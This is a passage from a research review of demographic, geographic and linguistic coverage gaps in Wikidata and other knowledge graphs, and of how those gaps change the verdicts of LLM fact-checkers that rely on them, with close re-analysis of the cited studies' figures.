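Figures on race in Wikidata are much less reliable than those on citizenship, because few entries record race or ethnicity. In Kronk's data, only 1.2% of people had an ethnic group listed. Shaik and colleagues sorted the 50 most common ethnic groups in Wikidata by hand into seven races. By this count, 38% of the people were white, compared with 18% of the world's population. White people made up 84% of the scientists, 71% of the engineers and 44% of the software developers.

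Shaik and colleagues conclude that Wikidata underrepresents all races other than white, but their overall figures do not support this. Black people made up 19% of those counted and 15% of the world's population, while Asian people made up 39% of those counted and 31% of the world's population. The world figures look doubtful, because the paper lists 31% of humanity as Asian and 25% as Middle Eastern but gives Asian countries 55% of the world's population and Middle Eastern countries 6%. In a later review of Wikidata's gaps, Ripoll and colleagues repeated the figure for white people as a share of everyone in Wikidata, although it applies only to people with a recorded ethnic group.

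Asian people were 1.1% of the scientists in the study. This low share probably reflects editors' habits more than which scientists have entries, since about 7% of the scientists with a recorded citizenship were from Asian countries. Editors seem to record ethnicity mainly for certain groups. The most common in Kronk's data were African American, Han Chinese and Ashkenazi Jewish.

The pattern is clearer for sexual orientation, which was recorded for only 0.2% of the people in Kronk's data. Three quarters of those people were not heterosexual. Editors apparently leave out what they consider unremarkable, so the recorded cases are not representative of the rest. The absence of either fact is therefore almost no evidence against a claim.

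### Rural birthplaces

Wikidata appears to contain very few people born in rural areas. Kronk matched birthplaces to a map that classes each square of land as urban or rural. Of the 1.8 million birthplaces she could classify, 2.5% were rural, compared with the worldwide benchmark she used of 27.4%.

The real gap may be smaller. She could not classify the birthplaces of another 508,000 people, often because the place's entry has no coordinates, and villages are more likely than cities to lack them. If all of those places were rural, the rural share would be 24%, only slightly below the benchmark. The map also shows settlement at a single date, so a village that a city has since absorbed counts as urban. The true share lies between 2.5% and 24%, too wide a range to say how severe the gap is.

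Birthplaces are often missing altogether. In Kronk's data, 36% of people had one, the same percentage that Galárraga and colleagues found in December 2015. The match may be a coincidence, because Kronk's sample is only part of Wikidata, but it gives no sign that the share of people with a recorded birthplace has grown.

### Occupations

The people in Wikidata are concentrated in a few occupations, particularly in sports. Zhang and Terveen studied 141,562 American citizens in Wikidata who were born since 1950 and had a known gender and occupation. Among those born from 1991 to 1995, 57% of the entries were for actors or for players of American football, basketball, soccer or baseball. More than 99% of the American football and baseball players were men, which helps to explain why women are scarce in the graph as a whole.

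Coverage also varies widely between learned professions. In the award lists that Zhang and Terveen checked, over 90% of the economists had an entry, but only about 40% of the chemists did. Some of the missing chemists may have had entries with too little information to identify them. The researchers counted a winner as found only if exactly one person with that name and profession turned up, and they sometimes found an entry with a matching name, an occupation such as "researcher" and almost nothing else. An entity linker would have the same difficulty, so an entry like that is hardly more useful to it than no entry.

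In the October 2019 copy, 54% of entries for people lacked at least one of four basic facts: gender, occupation, date of birth and citizenship.

Wikidata records a narrower range of occupations for people from less well-covered countries. Das and colleagues found 1,886 different occupations among Americans, 430 among Indians and 100 among Kenyans. Part of the gap arises because fewer people are recorded, since a random 3,220 Americans would also have far fewer than 1,886 occupations. The gender balance within occupations also differs by region. For example, the activists recorded are mostly women for the Arabian Peninsula but evenly split between men and women for Western countries.

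The largest reported difference in how complete entries are is in the arts. According to Ripoll and colleagues, a study by Ahmed and Poulter found that Western artists typically had four times as many statements as non-Western artists, and Western artworks nine times as many. This gap is much wider than the one between countries in the table above, perhaps because museums and auction houses have catalogued Western art in such detail. If the gap still exists, a checker may be able to confirm a Western painting's date, materials and owners, but little more than the title of a non-Western one.

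### Languages

Wikidata's triples are the same in every language, so the language gap is in the names, aliases and descriptions that software uses to find each entry. If a Chinese text mentions someone whose entry has no Chinese name, the software may not find the entry, even if it contains many facts.

The table shows how many of the people in Kronk's August 2026 data have a name and a description in each language.

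| Language | Has a name | Has a description |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 88% |
| German | 68% | 45% |
| French | 63% | 39% |
| Chinese | 42% | 20% |
| Hindi | 18% | 8% |
| Swahili | 5% | 2% |

Languages with more speakers do not always have more names in the graphs. Hindi has several times as many native speakers as German but about a quarter as many names. A missing name also causes more trouble in some languages than in others. Swahili uses the Latin alphabet, so a Swahili text will often spell a foreign name as the English entry does. Hindi and Chinese texts write it in their own scripts, so a program that compares spellings cannot match it to the English entry without a translation.

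Conia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Coverage and Precision of Textual Information in Multilingual Knowledge Graphs*, measured how often Wikidata entries have names in nine languages other than English, and how this varies with popularity. They took entries whose Wikipedia article had at least 100 views between May 2022 and April 2023 and ranked them by views. Even the top 10% had large gaps in German, Spanish and French. Among the rarely viewed entries, fewer than 15% had a name in Japanese or Chinese. Coverage is probably lower still for the most obscure subjects, which the study leaves out.

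Some of the names that Wikidata does have are wrong. Conia and colleagues took 1,000 of the most viewed entries in each of ten languages and had people check every name. Of the 23,495 Wikidata names checked, 20% were incorrect or imprecise, with rates of 10% in English and 32% in Chinese. One Spanish entry gave the French soccer player Olivier Giroud's first name as "Oliver". A checker that relies on such a name could fail to link the correct spelling to the entry, or mark it as an error.

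According to Ripoll and colleagues, a 2017 study by Kaffee and colleagues similarly found that eleven languages accounted for half of the language content in Wikidata, and that most languages had almost none. The study also found that relations, such as "date of birth", had names in many more languages than entries did. A system working in a smaller language is therefore more likely to recognize the relation in a claim than to find the entry for the person.

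### Earlier centuries

Graciotti and colleagues measured Wikidata's coverage of historical people using sentences from British music periodicals published between 1823 and 1900. Annotators had marked every person in the sentences and looked for a matching entry. They found entries for 492 different people and none for 402, so 45% were missing. A typical person without an entry is a "Miss Orton", who sang solo parts in a concert that *The Musical Times* reported in 1876.

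Mentions of women were about twice as likely as mentions of men to refer to someone without an entry (55% against 27%). Graciotti and colleagues describe these percentages as the gender split among the missing, but they add up to only 82%. Read as rates for each gender, they match the study's total of 745 mentions of people without an entry, out of 2,370. By contrast, women and men among the modern American academics had entries about equally often.

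Wikidata listed an occupation for 99% of the people who had an entry, a date of birth for 97% and a citizenship for 85%, so almost the whole gap in this group consists of missing entries. New entries for the missing people would be less complete. The team searched the periodicals and the web by hand for 113 of them and found an occupation for 94% but a date of birth for only 15%. If these details were added, a checker could confirm that Miss Orton was a singer, but it would still return "not enough information" for claims about her birth.

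The shortage of women varies by period. Graciotti and colleagues cite a database by Laouenan and colleagues of 2.29 million notable people from 3500 BC to 2018. The share of women in Wikipedia's Western editions was lowest around 1750, at 5% to 10%, and had risen to 20% to 30% by 2018. Among the Americans in Zhang and Terveen's data, women were 20% to 25% of those born in each year from 1950 to 1990 and 42% of those born in 2000. The last figure is based on fewer than 300 people, mostly too young in 2019 to be notable for much besides acting, singing or sports.

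Wikidata also covers more people from recent periods than from earlier ones, as would any graph that depends on published sources. Ripoll and colleagues found only one study of this imbalance in Wikidata, by Abián and colleagues, who think it reflects what readers look for and what Wikipedia already covers.

### Companies

Organizations have received far less attention than people. Varga (2026), in *Per-Entity Bias Mapping for AI Visibility*, looked up 100 Hungarian companies in Wikidata and in the English and Hungarian Wikipedias. Half were prominent, such as the bank OTP and the oil company MOL, and half were small firms little known abroad. He found 48% of the prominent companies and 12% of the small ones in at least one of the three.

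Varga describes the prominent companies as about seven times more likely to be covered, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Of the 50 companies in each group, 24 of the prominent ones (48%) were found and 6 of the others (12%), which is four times the share. The difference is too large to be chance, but with groups this small its size is uncertain.

Some of Varga's lookups also seem to be wrong. He found 46% of the prominent companies in the Hungarian Wikipedia but only 24% in Wikidata. Nearly every Wikipedia article has a Wikidata entry, so his Wikidata search must have missed many. He also found English articles for 10% of the small firms and Hungarian ones for only 2%, which is odd for companies with little presence abroad. Some of those English articles may be about something else with the same name.

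Varga, the sole author, works at Neural Awareness in Budapest. Varga argues that companies need individual audits of how AI systems describe them, which such a firm might sell, and lists no competing interests. The coverage figures are a small part of the study and easy to repeat, so the possible conflict of interest is less of a worry for them than for the broader claims about AI visibility. The sample includes only Hungarian companies, so it can't show whether they fare worse than, say, Dutch ones.

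### Graphs other than Wikidata

Nearly all of these figures are for Wikidata. FactNet offers a rough substitute for figures on DBpedia, which extracts its facts mostly from the structured parts of Wikipedia articles. Shen and colleagues repeated their breakdown using only facts that match a link or an infobox, the box of key facts beside many articles. The female share fell from 22.1% to 20.3%, the share of Europe and North America rose from 52% to 55%, and that of sub-Saharan Africa fell from 5.0% to 4.4%. DBpedia's gaps may therefore be slightly wider than Wikidata's, although DBpedia draws on fewer languages and has its own extraction rules.

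The only direct comparison is by Abián and colleagues, who found, according to Ripoll and colleagues, that other graphs based on Wikipedia favor recent people even more than Wikidata does. Wikidata's figures are the best guide to coverage in the current YAGO, which draws on Wikidata.

None of these studies measures a commercial graph. Google's Knowledge Graph probably lacks some of the same people as Wikipedia, but its other sources could fill those gaps or add new ones. A business directory, for instance, might cover small Hungarian firms far better than Wikidata does but have nothing on nineteenth-century singers. Developers who build a checker on a commercial graph have no published coverage figures like those above to help them decide how much weight to give a missing fact.

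## How can a gap be measured, and where do the gaps come from?

Coverage is the fraction of what a knowledge graph ought to contain that it does contain. The graph's contents are easy to count, but the total it ought to contain is usually unknown. It is as hard to tell whether a group is complete as whether a single entry is, because a list of the singers in Wikidata doesn't show how many are missing.

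Measuring a gap therefore requires a stand-in for the complete graph. Researchers have used the world's population, the subjects that readers look up, other entries in the same graph, and statistical estimates of how many entries should exist. The choice of stand-in affects the result and sometimes reverses it.

### Population and readers' interests

In *Debiasing Knowledge Graphs*, Janowicz, Yan and colleagues plotted more than a million entries with coordinates from the English DBpedia on a map of population density. The entries cluster where people live in Europe, Japan, Australia and the United States, but not in large parts of Asia, Africa and South America. The pattern was much the same in other language versions of DBpedia and in GeoNames, a separate database of place names, so the choice of English cannot explain it. The comparison is visual and gives no figure for the size of the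 shortfall.

Population is a crude measure of gaps because graphs differ in what they aim to record. Janowicz and colleagues compare theaters in three databases. GeoNames aims to list every theater that exists today, DBpedia has those of cultural or historical interest, and the Getty Thesaurus of Geographic Names has those that matter to works of art. A new suburban theater missing from both GeoNames and the Getty thesaurus is a gap only in GeoNames.

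Abián, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2022), in *An Analysis of Content Gaps Versus User Needs*, compared Wikidata's gaps with what its users look for. According to Ripoll and colleagues, they found that differences in coverage between people of different citizenships, which are linked to a country's level of development, were larger than users' interests would explain. But Wikidata's greater coverage of recent people seemed to fit those interests.

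This measure suits a fact-checker better than population does, because a fact-checker has to check claims about whatever people ask. But demand depends partly on supply, since a page that does not exist gets no views and people who rarely find anything in their own language have less reason to look. Page views may therefore understate interest in neglected subjects.

### Comparing an entry with others like it

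Recoin, a tool that Wikidata's editors can switch on, scores an entry by comparing it with similar ones, which for people means those with the same occupation. It finds the relations the entry lacks, averages the frequencies of the five that are most common among similar entries, and subtracts that average from 100%.

*Recoin* (Balaraman, Razniewski and Nutt, 2018) uses Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, as an example. Wikidata listed him as a philosopher and blogger. The five relations used in his score, which included "award received" and "religion", each appeared in 6% to 12% of the entries for philosophers and bloggers. Subtracting their average, 8.38%, from 100% gave Sanger a score of 91.62%. Among roughly 215,000 soccer players, about 45% scored below 75%, and only 0.3% scored 95% or more.

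The tool's weakness is that it compares the graph with itself. If only 5% of the entries for some occupation had a date of birth, an entry without one would lose at most one percentage point, although everybody has a date of birth. People with no entry do not affect the score at all. Balaraman and colleagues also warn of cultural bias, since the tool expects entries from other countries to be as full as those from the English-speaking world, which get the most editing. Having several occupations can also lower a person's score. The chess champion Garry Kasparov scored below some obscure players because the tool also expected him to have the relations typical of his other occupations.

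### Estimating how many entries are missing

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, tagging and releasing them, and then catching more. If most of the later catch already has tags, few animals remain unseen. Luggen, Difallah and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to Wikidata's edit history in *Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs*. They treated an edit involving an entry as a sighting and recorded which entries of a class, such as volcanoes, were sighted in each 30-day period.

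One of their formulas is N = D + f₁(k − 1)/k. Here N is the estimated size of the class, D is the number of entries seen so far, k is the number of periods, and f₁ is the number of entries seen in only one period. When k is large, the estimated number of unseen members is about f₁.

*Estimating Gender Completeness in Wikipedia* (Patel, Chen et al., 2024) applies the formula separately to Wikipedia's biographies of women and men. It groups edits from January 2019 to December 2023 into one-week periods, so k is about 261. It counts 25 articles on female engineers and estimates that there should be 32, which implies that seven of the 25 were edited in only one week, since 25 + 7 × 260/261 ≈ 32. The same reasoning gives 86 such articles among the 785 on male engineers, and an estimate of 871.

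Patel and colleagues also tried the formula N = D/(1 − f₁/n), where n is the total number of sightings. Because n is much larger than f₁, this estimate is barely larger than D.

| Engineers | Articles (D) | Seen in one week only (f₁) | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 25 | 7 | 32, so 78% complete | 25, so 100% complete |
| Men | 785 | 86 | 871, so 90% complete | 790, so 99% complete |

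By the first formula, Wikipedia is missing female engineers more often than male ones. The second formula, applied to the same edits, gives a very slight difference in the other direction. The first did better in Luggen and colleagues' tests on incomplete classes, but its estimate for female engineers depends on seven articles. Across the occupations that Patel and colleagues studied, men's coverage was more complete in 16 and women's in 13 by the first formula, but the researchers had no true totals to check these estimates against.

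Even by the first formula, a complete Wikipedia would have 32 women among 903 engineers, or 3.5%, compared with 3.1% now. The method extrapolates from the people editors already write about, so a group they ignore altogether adds nothing to the estimated total.

Luggen and colleagues tested their formulas on eight classes that had an outside count. In 2018, Wikidata had all but two of the 6,258 municipalities in the Czech Republic and 98% of Van Gogh's 864 paintings, but only 68% of Mexico's 93 cathedrals and 44% of about a million mountains. The formulas usually came closer to the true total than a count of the existing entries did, but for mountains the best formula reduced the error by only 14%.

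The outside counts also have problems. Luggen and colleagues call the figure for mountains "rather suggestive", and the one for volcanoes comes from a US Geological Survey page on active volcanoes, though Wikidata's class may include inactive ones. They also assume that a class has a fixed size, and they suggest developing different models for people and musicians, because edits concentrate on the popular ones. Their method is therefore least suited to people, the group whose coverage bias has been studied most.

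### Do the graphs mirror inequality or add to it?

About 22% of the people in Wikidata are women, far below their share of the population. Zhang and Terveen used two other baselines for five academic professions in the United States. Women made up a smaller share of these professions in Wikidata than in government workforce statistics, but about the same share as among winners of the professions' awards. They concluded that Wikidata was no more biased in these fields than real-world judgments of who is notable.

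That conclusion depends on accepting award lists as the standard, and Zhang and Terveen take no position on whether the awards are fair. Their finding of no significant difference between Wikidata and the award lists (p = 0.41) is also weak support, because a test on only five professions could detect only a large or very consistent difference. Outside academia, however, the many entries for male athletes add to the skew.

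Members of the European Parliament are a better test because the full list is public. Hollink, van Aggelen and van Ossenbruggen (2018), in *Using the Web of Data to Study Gender Differences*, studied 3,662 past and current members, 969 (26%) of them women. In Wikidata, women's and men's entries each had a median of 20 facts.

The contents differed more than the totals. Wikidata named a child for 5.7% of the men and 1.9% of the women, and a spouse for 3.3% of the men and 5.7% of the women. Hollink and colleagues think age explains much of this, because most of the women had entered parliament more recently and their children were less likely to be old enough to have entries of their own. Whatever the cause, a checker could confirm a true claim about a male member's child roughly three times as often as one about a female member's child.

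Of 23 Wikipedia language editions, ten covered a higher share of the female members and thirteen a higher share of the male ones. The editions that covered the fewest members tended to favor men the most. Editors may write men's biographies first, but Hollink and colleagues did not check the edit histories to test this. Editions that favored women were generally in the languages of countries that had sent more women to the parliament. Malta was an exception in 2017, when four of its six members were women but the Maltese edition favored men.

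These results can be read as showing that Wikidata did not cause the imbalance. Voters and parties produced a parliament with almost three men for every woman, and Wikidata's editors then described the men and women equally fully. Ripoll and colleagues write that such a difference may not be a gap, or at least not one that Wikidata can fix.

On the other reading, an accurate record can still pass inequality on. Kraft and Usbeck (2022), in *The Lifecycle of "Facts"*, argue that a graph containing only male US presidents is true to history, but that software generalizing from it would predict that only men can hold the office. Janowicz and colleagues showed this by running rule-finding software on the popes, five-star generals and US presidents in DBpedia. The software inferred with high confidence that all US presidents are male, as it did for popes, although only the rule about popes is true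 by definition. A checker that used such rules to fill its gaps would flag a true report of a woman's election as president.

Both readings can be right because they concern different errors. A checker that only looks up facts will wrongly flag true claims about women more often than those about men if more of them are missing, whatever share of the entries are about women. By that measure, coverage of men and women is about even for members of parliament and American award winners. But members of parliament are prominent, and Hollink and colleagues cite an earlier study by Wagner and colleagues, which found that Wikipedia's bias against women was small among very notable people and large among less notable ones. Hollink and colleagues' own data did not confirm this. Among members who rarely spoke in parliament, women had articles in slightly more editions than men. However, they acknowledge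 that even the least active member is fairly notable.

Gaps can also change over time. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reviews a study of biology professors from 2014 to 2024, in which the trend reversed in 2022 and women became more likely than men to have a Wikipedia biography. A checker that uses an old copy of a graph may therefore have a bias that the current version no longer has.

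### Gaps made by the graph and gaps inherited from its sources

Ripoll and colleagues give the broadest account of the gaps researchers have measured. They searched four publication databases, kept only peer-reviewed studies with quantitative evidence about Wikidata, and followed citations to reach a total of 45 studies. They sort the gaps by gender, race, socio-economic conditions, occupation, recency and geography, which they divide into citizenship, culture and language.

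A gap in any of these categories may be an entry that is absent, poor in quality, wrong, or correct but incomplete. A wrong entry is the most dangerous for a checker, because it can contradict a true claim even under the open-world rule.

The review also separates intrinsic gaps, which arise in Wikidata, from extrinsic gaps, which Wikidata inherits. A gap is intrinsic if it neither appears in the sources nor accurately reflects the world. Ripoll and colleagues give the example of Wikidata's fuller coverage of Western art, because they see nothing in the number or notability of the artists to justify the difference. Their example of an extrinsic gap is the shortage of female members of parliament from some countries.

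The distinction is useful because it shows who could close a gap, but it is hard to apply. To call the gap in art intrinsic, one would also have to show that museum catalogues and other sources describe non-Western artists as fully as Western ones. Even when editors copy their sources faithfully, the graph can be biased because the sources misrepresent the world.

The gender gap shows how hard it is to find where a gap comes from. Ripoll and colleagues cite the same study, by Abián and colleagues, once for the view that the gap comes from society or Wikidata's sources, not from the actions of its community, and once for the view that the behavior of editors and readers can explain it. Zhang and Terveen's results suggest that both views are partly true, since editors add many athletes but treat male and female academics alike.

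### Who edits, and what the rules let in

Kraft and Usbeck reviewed 18 papers on social bias in knowledge graphs and traced the bias through the stages of building a graph, from the people who enter facts, to the schema, to the software that extracts facts from text. Notability rules and the supply of sources also cause bias, because they affect which facts people can enter.

The makeup of Wikipedia's editors is well documented. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) cites a worldwide Wikimedia Foundation survey in which 80% of editors identified as male, 14% as women and 5% as gender diverse, with more than one answer possible. But Ripoll and colleagues found little evidence on who edits Wikidata and say it is unclear whether the Wikipedia figures apply to its editors.

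The link between who edits Wikidata and what it lacks is mostly inferred. Zhang and Terveen suggest that editors add what interests them, so a mostly male group would add many entries on male athletes, but they had no data on Wikidata's editors to test this. However, according to Patel and colleagues, Abián and colleagues found that Wikidata's editors tend not to work on underrepresented subjects.

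Much of the editing is automated, and Farda-Sarbas (2024) found that bots have been active in Wikidata since it began. Zhang and Terveen think the bots' imports from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* may be one reason men's and women's entries are similarly complete. For imported content, the important choice is which database to use, and a bot's owner may make that choice once for thousands of entries.

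Wikidata's notability rule is another filter. One of its criteria is that serious, publicly available references can describe the subject, so a person whom newspapers and reference works ignored may fail the test even if an editor wants to add her. The evidence that such rules affect women more comes from Wikipedia, whose rules are different. StoryData's *Wiki... Women?* summarizes a 2023 workshop paper on debates over deleting articles. Editors often judged women's biographies not notable and were more likely to delete them, although the debates over women also drew more votes because female editors mobilized to save the articles. Whose Knowledge?, a campaign group, argues in *Wikidata* that disputes over notability and reliable sources move into Wikidata along with the content. That is plausible, but the argument is based on Wikipedia's experience, not on measurements of Wikidata.

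### What the sources contain

Even a determined editor can add only what sources record. The clearest evidence is the search for Victorian musicians described above, which found a date of birth for only 15%. Changing Wikidata's rules or editors would not supply the other dates. Janowicz and colleagues attribute the thin coverage of much of Asia, Africa and South America to history, money, different data-sharing habits and the lack of free government data. The similar pattern in GeoNames and in government data supports the idea that the cause lies outside DBpedia, but the researchers did not measure how much each factor contributes.

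Sources also leave out what everyone takes for granted. Kraft and Usbeck call this reporting bias, and their example is that nobody bothers to write that a banana is yellow. "Researcher" is the most common occupation in Wikidata, according to one of the papers they reviewed, although only about 2% of people in the United States are researchers. Kraft and Usbeck suggest reporting bias as the likely reason, but it is at least as likely that many of these researchers were added because they wrote scholarly articles that are in Wikidata.

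### The schema

A graph's schema is its set of types and relations, with rules about how to use them. The assumptions of the people who write it affect what the graph can hold. Kraft and Usbeck give the examples of how many people someone may be married to, and whether to class a person as a terrorist or a protester. If the schema allows one spouse at a time, a true claim about a man's second wife in a country where polygamy is legal will look like a contradiction to a checker.

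Schemas can also be more detailed for some subjects than for others. Janowicz and colleagues note that databases of points of interest often have dozens or hundreds of types of restaurants, bars and music venues but only a handful for natural features such as rivers. Their numerical evidence is weaker. They report that the 168 types of place in DBpedia have an average of only 0.994 links each, but any simple tree of 168 types has the same average because it has 167 links.

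Ripoll and colleagues found Wikidata schemas for Swedish soccer players and Chilean women's soccer players, but none for players from anywhere else. Editors working on those two groups have a list of facts to fill in, while editors working on other players must decide for themselves what to include. Nobody seems to have measured whether this makes the entries for those two groups fuller. The best evidence that a schema can cause a gap comes from medicine. Kraft and Usbeck describe work by Geller and Kollapally, who found that missing terms in medical vocabularies led to underreporting of incidents involving race.

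### Automatic extraction

Some graphs take facts from prose, using software that finds the names in a sentence and then the relations between them. The evidence here is experimental, so the cause is clearer than for the other gaps. Kraft and Usbeck report that Mehrabi and colleagues put male and female names from 139 years of census data into template sentences such as "<Name> is going to school". CoreNLP, a widely used language-processing program, made more errors with the female names. Mishra and colleagues ran a similar test with names associated with different ethnic groups and found that, averaged across several programs, performance was worse on non-white names than on white ones.

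The second step can also go wrong. Gaut and colleagues tested OpenNRE, a relation-extraction program, on Wikipedia sentences. It detected the relation "spouse" more reliably for men than for women, even though the data contained more women with a spouse. Li and colleagues had a language model identify the relation in a sentence from either the names alone or the rest of the sentence alone. The model did better with the names, so its answers depended partly on who the people were.

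These experiments show bias in extraction software, not in any particular graph. Wikidata and DBpedia depend little on such software, so extraction errors probably explain little of their gaps. These errors matter more for a checker that builds its own triples, as the system by Gong and colleagues does from web pages. If its extraction fails more often on some groups' names, the web search will help least with the people the graph already covers badly.

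## Does the choice of graph change which claims are flagged?

A checker can flag different claims in the same answer when it uses graphs with different gaps. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) tested this in medicine by running one checker with two graphs. DRKG, a graph for finding new uses for existing drugs, covered 62.7% of the entity pairs in the claims, while BioPortal, a broader collection of medical vocabularies, covered 94.2%. The checker marked 29.2% of claims as contradicted without a graph, 34.2% with DRKG and 25.2% with BioPortal.

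Ji and colleagues attribute the nine-point difference between the graphs to coverage. Their experiment shows that changing the graph can change many verdicts, but the evidence that coverage is the reason is weak.

### One checker with two medical graphs

Three medical language models wrote the answers, using passages that search software retrieved from the medical literature. The questions came from four public collections and ranged from research questions about PubMed abstracts to health questions people posted on Reddit.

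The checker splits each answer into atomic claims written as triples, such as "Ibuprofen, may cause, GI bleeding". A text checker then estimates how likely the retrieved passages are to support each claim, contradict it or do neither. For this step, Ji and colleagues used small language models they had trained to imitate GPT-4.1's judgments, and repeated the test with GPT-4.1 itself.

Next, the software looks up the claim's subject and object in the graph and gives the claim a plausibility score between 0 and 1. If it cannot match them, the claim keeps the verdict from the text.

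The two graphs use different scoring methods. For DRKG, a method called TransE represents each entity and relation as a list of numbers, and scores a claim higher the closer the sum of the subject's and relation's numbers is to the object's. For BioPortal, a claim scores 0.9 if a vocabulary links its two terms directly, 0.8 if a mapping between vocabularies links them, and 0.2 to 0.7 if they only share broader categories.

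Either score can be low even when no triple conflicts with the claim. A BioPortal score is low when the software finds only a distant connection between the terms, or none. The checker thus applies a softer form of the closed-world rule, in which a claim's absence from the graph lowers its score.

### How the checker combines text and graph

Ji and colleagues combine the two signals with the formula

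P = σ(β · logit(p) + (1 − β) · logit(s))

Here p is the text checker's probability that the passages support the claim, s is the graph's score, and β is the weight given to the text. The logit of a probability x is ln(x/(1 − x)), the logarithm of its odds, and σ turns the result back into a probability. A graph score below 0.5 has a negative logit and lowers the claim's final probability, while a score above 0.5 raises it.

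Their main example is the false claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. Aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness, in these children. The retrieved passages did not mention this risk, so the text checker gave p = 0.93, while the graph gave s = 0.05. With β = 0.7, the value that Ji and colleagues recommend, the formula gives P = 0.72, which is above their recommended threshold of 0.5, so the false claim would still pass. They report a combined score of 0.18, which would require a β of about 0.26.

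Applying the formula to every matched claim caused errors, especially for lifestyle advice, where BioPortal often found only a distant connection and gave a low score to a claim that the passages clearly supported. Ji and colleagues therefore added a gating rule, under which the checker uses the formula only if p is above 0.7 and s is below 0.3, and otherwise keeps the text-based verdict. These conditions held for 12.3% of the matched claims.

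A true claim that the passages support and the graph lacks meets both conditions, so the rule does not screen out the gaps that matter most. The main protection for such a claim is the weight on the text. With β = 0.7 and p = 0.93, the claim would fall below the threshold only if the graph's score were below about 0.002. Even with p = 0.7, the graph's score would have to be below about 0.12.

The gating rule can only lower a claim's support, because it applies only when the graph's score is lower than the text's. A gated checker should therefore never support more claims, or contradict fewer, than the text checker alone. Yet Ji and colleagues report that the gated checker supported more claims and contradicted fewer for all three models. Some other step must be responsible, perhaps the one that turns the combined score back into a verdict.

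### Does coverage explain the difference?

The figures of 29.2% and 34.2% are averages over four models. One of them, PMC-LLaMA-13B, had by far the highest rates, 57.3% without a graph and 73.4% with DRKG. Ji and colleagues say they left it out of the main comparison because the software extracted so few claims from its answers. The table gives the results for the other three models.

| Claims marked as contradicted (%) | Text only | DRKG | BioPortal, ungated | BioPortal, gated |
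|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Qwen2-7B | 20.7 | 10.4 | 20.8 | 9.1 |
| Med42-Llama3-8B | 24.3 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 22.4 |
| Meditron3-8B | 14.6 | 27.3 | 15.7 | 13.5 |
| Average of the three | 19.9 | 21.1 | 20.4 | 15.0 |
| Same average, GPT-4.1 as text checker | 20.2 | 24.9 | 21.2 | 20.0 |

Without the fourth model, DRKG raised the average by 1.2 points instead of 5.0. It halved the rate for Med-Qwen2-7B and nearly doubled it for Meditron3-8B. Coverage cannot explain these opposite effects, because DRKG covered about 56% of the entity pairs in one model's claims and 57% in the other's.

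The headline comparison is also between an ungated DRKG and a gated BioPortal. Ji and colleagues did not report a gated DRKG because nearly all its scores fall below the gating threshold, so gating would have made little difference. With both graphs ungated, the averages differ by less than one point (21.1% and 20.4%).

Even the effect of gating is uncertain. Ji and colleagues write that it lowered the rate by 0.7 to 2.4 points, but their table shows a drop of 11.7 points for Med-Qwen2-7B, to 9.1%. If 9.1 is a misprint for 19.1, the drop is 1.7 points and the gated average is 18.3%.

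The best evidence that DRKG did harm comes from the test with GPT-4.1 as the text checker, where DRKG raised the average by almost five points. For two of the three models, the supported and contradicted claims add up to 100% with DRKG, so no claim had the verdict "not enough information", compared with 12% and 21% of claims without a graph. Adding DRKG seems to have forced the undecided claims to be marked as supported or contradicted, and some of them became contradictions.

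Matches to the wrong entry or to a low-scoring pair are a more likely cause of the harm than missing entities, because a claim that the software cannot match keeps its text verdict. When annotators checked 100 of the DRKG matches, the subject was right in 78% and the object in 76%, so at least 24 of the 100 claims had at least one wrong match. The software matched names to DRKG by spelling, while for BioPortal it also compared synonyms and meanings.

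In the version of TransE that Ji and colleagues used, the raw score can never exceed 0.5, even for a triple that is in the graph. They blend it with a name-matching score and sometimes rescale it. Without those adjustments, DRKG would lower the score of every matched claim, regardless of coverage.

Ji and colleagues also argue that BioPortal's advantage was largest in the two question sets where DRKG's coverage was lowest, PubMedQA and MedQuAD. But by their own count, DRKG covered 74% of MedQuAD's claims, the second-highest share among the four question sets. For PubMedQA, one of their tables gives 45% and another implies about 65%.

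### Did the graph make the verdicts better?

Ji and colleagues' "hallucination rate" is the share of claims that the checker marks as contradicted, so a lower rate is an improvement only if the claims it stopped rejecting are true. The small models' contradiction verdicts are also unreliable. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 41% against GPT-4.1's labels.

Two graduate students with training in biomedical or health sciences judged 86 claims whose verdict changed when the checker used the graph, to see whether the changes were improvements. Ji and colleagues report that the students agreed with the BioPortal verdict 69.8% of the time and with the text-only verdict 63.4% of the time.

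These two percentages add up to more than 100%, so they cannot both describe changed verdicts. If one verdict is "supported" and the other is not, a student can agree with only one of them. Even if the percentages are right for some wider sample, a gap of 6.4 points among 86 claims is five or six claims.

The students also had to judge each claim only from the retrieved passages, the same evidence the text checker used. They could tell when the text checker misread a passage, but not when the graph supplied a fact that the passages left out, as in the aspirin example. They did not judge the extra contradictions that DRKG produced, so nobody has shown that those were false flags.

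The results by subject suggest that a medical graph improves the verdicts on some claims and worsens those on others. Ji and colleagues report that the graph corrected 72% of the changed verdicts on drug side effects, 68% of those on treatments and 51% of those on genes and diseases. It made the verdict worse for 23% of the claims about lifestyle and general guidelines. These groups contain 199 claims, more than twice the 86 in the human check, and the paper does not explain the difference.

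### Coverage also depends on the matching software

Shen and colleagues better isolated the effect of the amount of evidence by testing one checker on FactNet's claims twice, once with all the evidence and once without Wikipedia's infoboxes and tables. The share of correct verdicts fell from 70.1% to 66.2%. The drop was modest even though about 38% of the supported claims had evidence in an infobox, perhaps because the articles' sentences often repeat those facts. The experiment does not show whether the extra wrong verdicts were mostly false flags or missed errors.

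A graph's measured coverage also depends on the software that searches it. *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (2025) reports that only 35.9% of the people, places and things named in a set of summaries matched a Wikidata entry, even with aliases included, while 55.2% matched a database of Wikipedia articles. Since nearly every Wikipedia article has a Wikidata entry, the lower figure must come largely from the matching. Switching from one source to the other would therefore cause a large change in flags that had little to do with their contents.

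The researchers then replaced both databases with encyclopedia-style descriptions of the entities written by GPT-4o. This fills every gap, but the checker now relies on a language model's memory, the kind of source it was supposed to check.

### Adding web search to DBpedia

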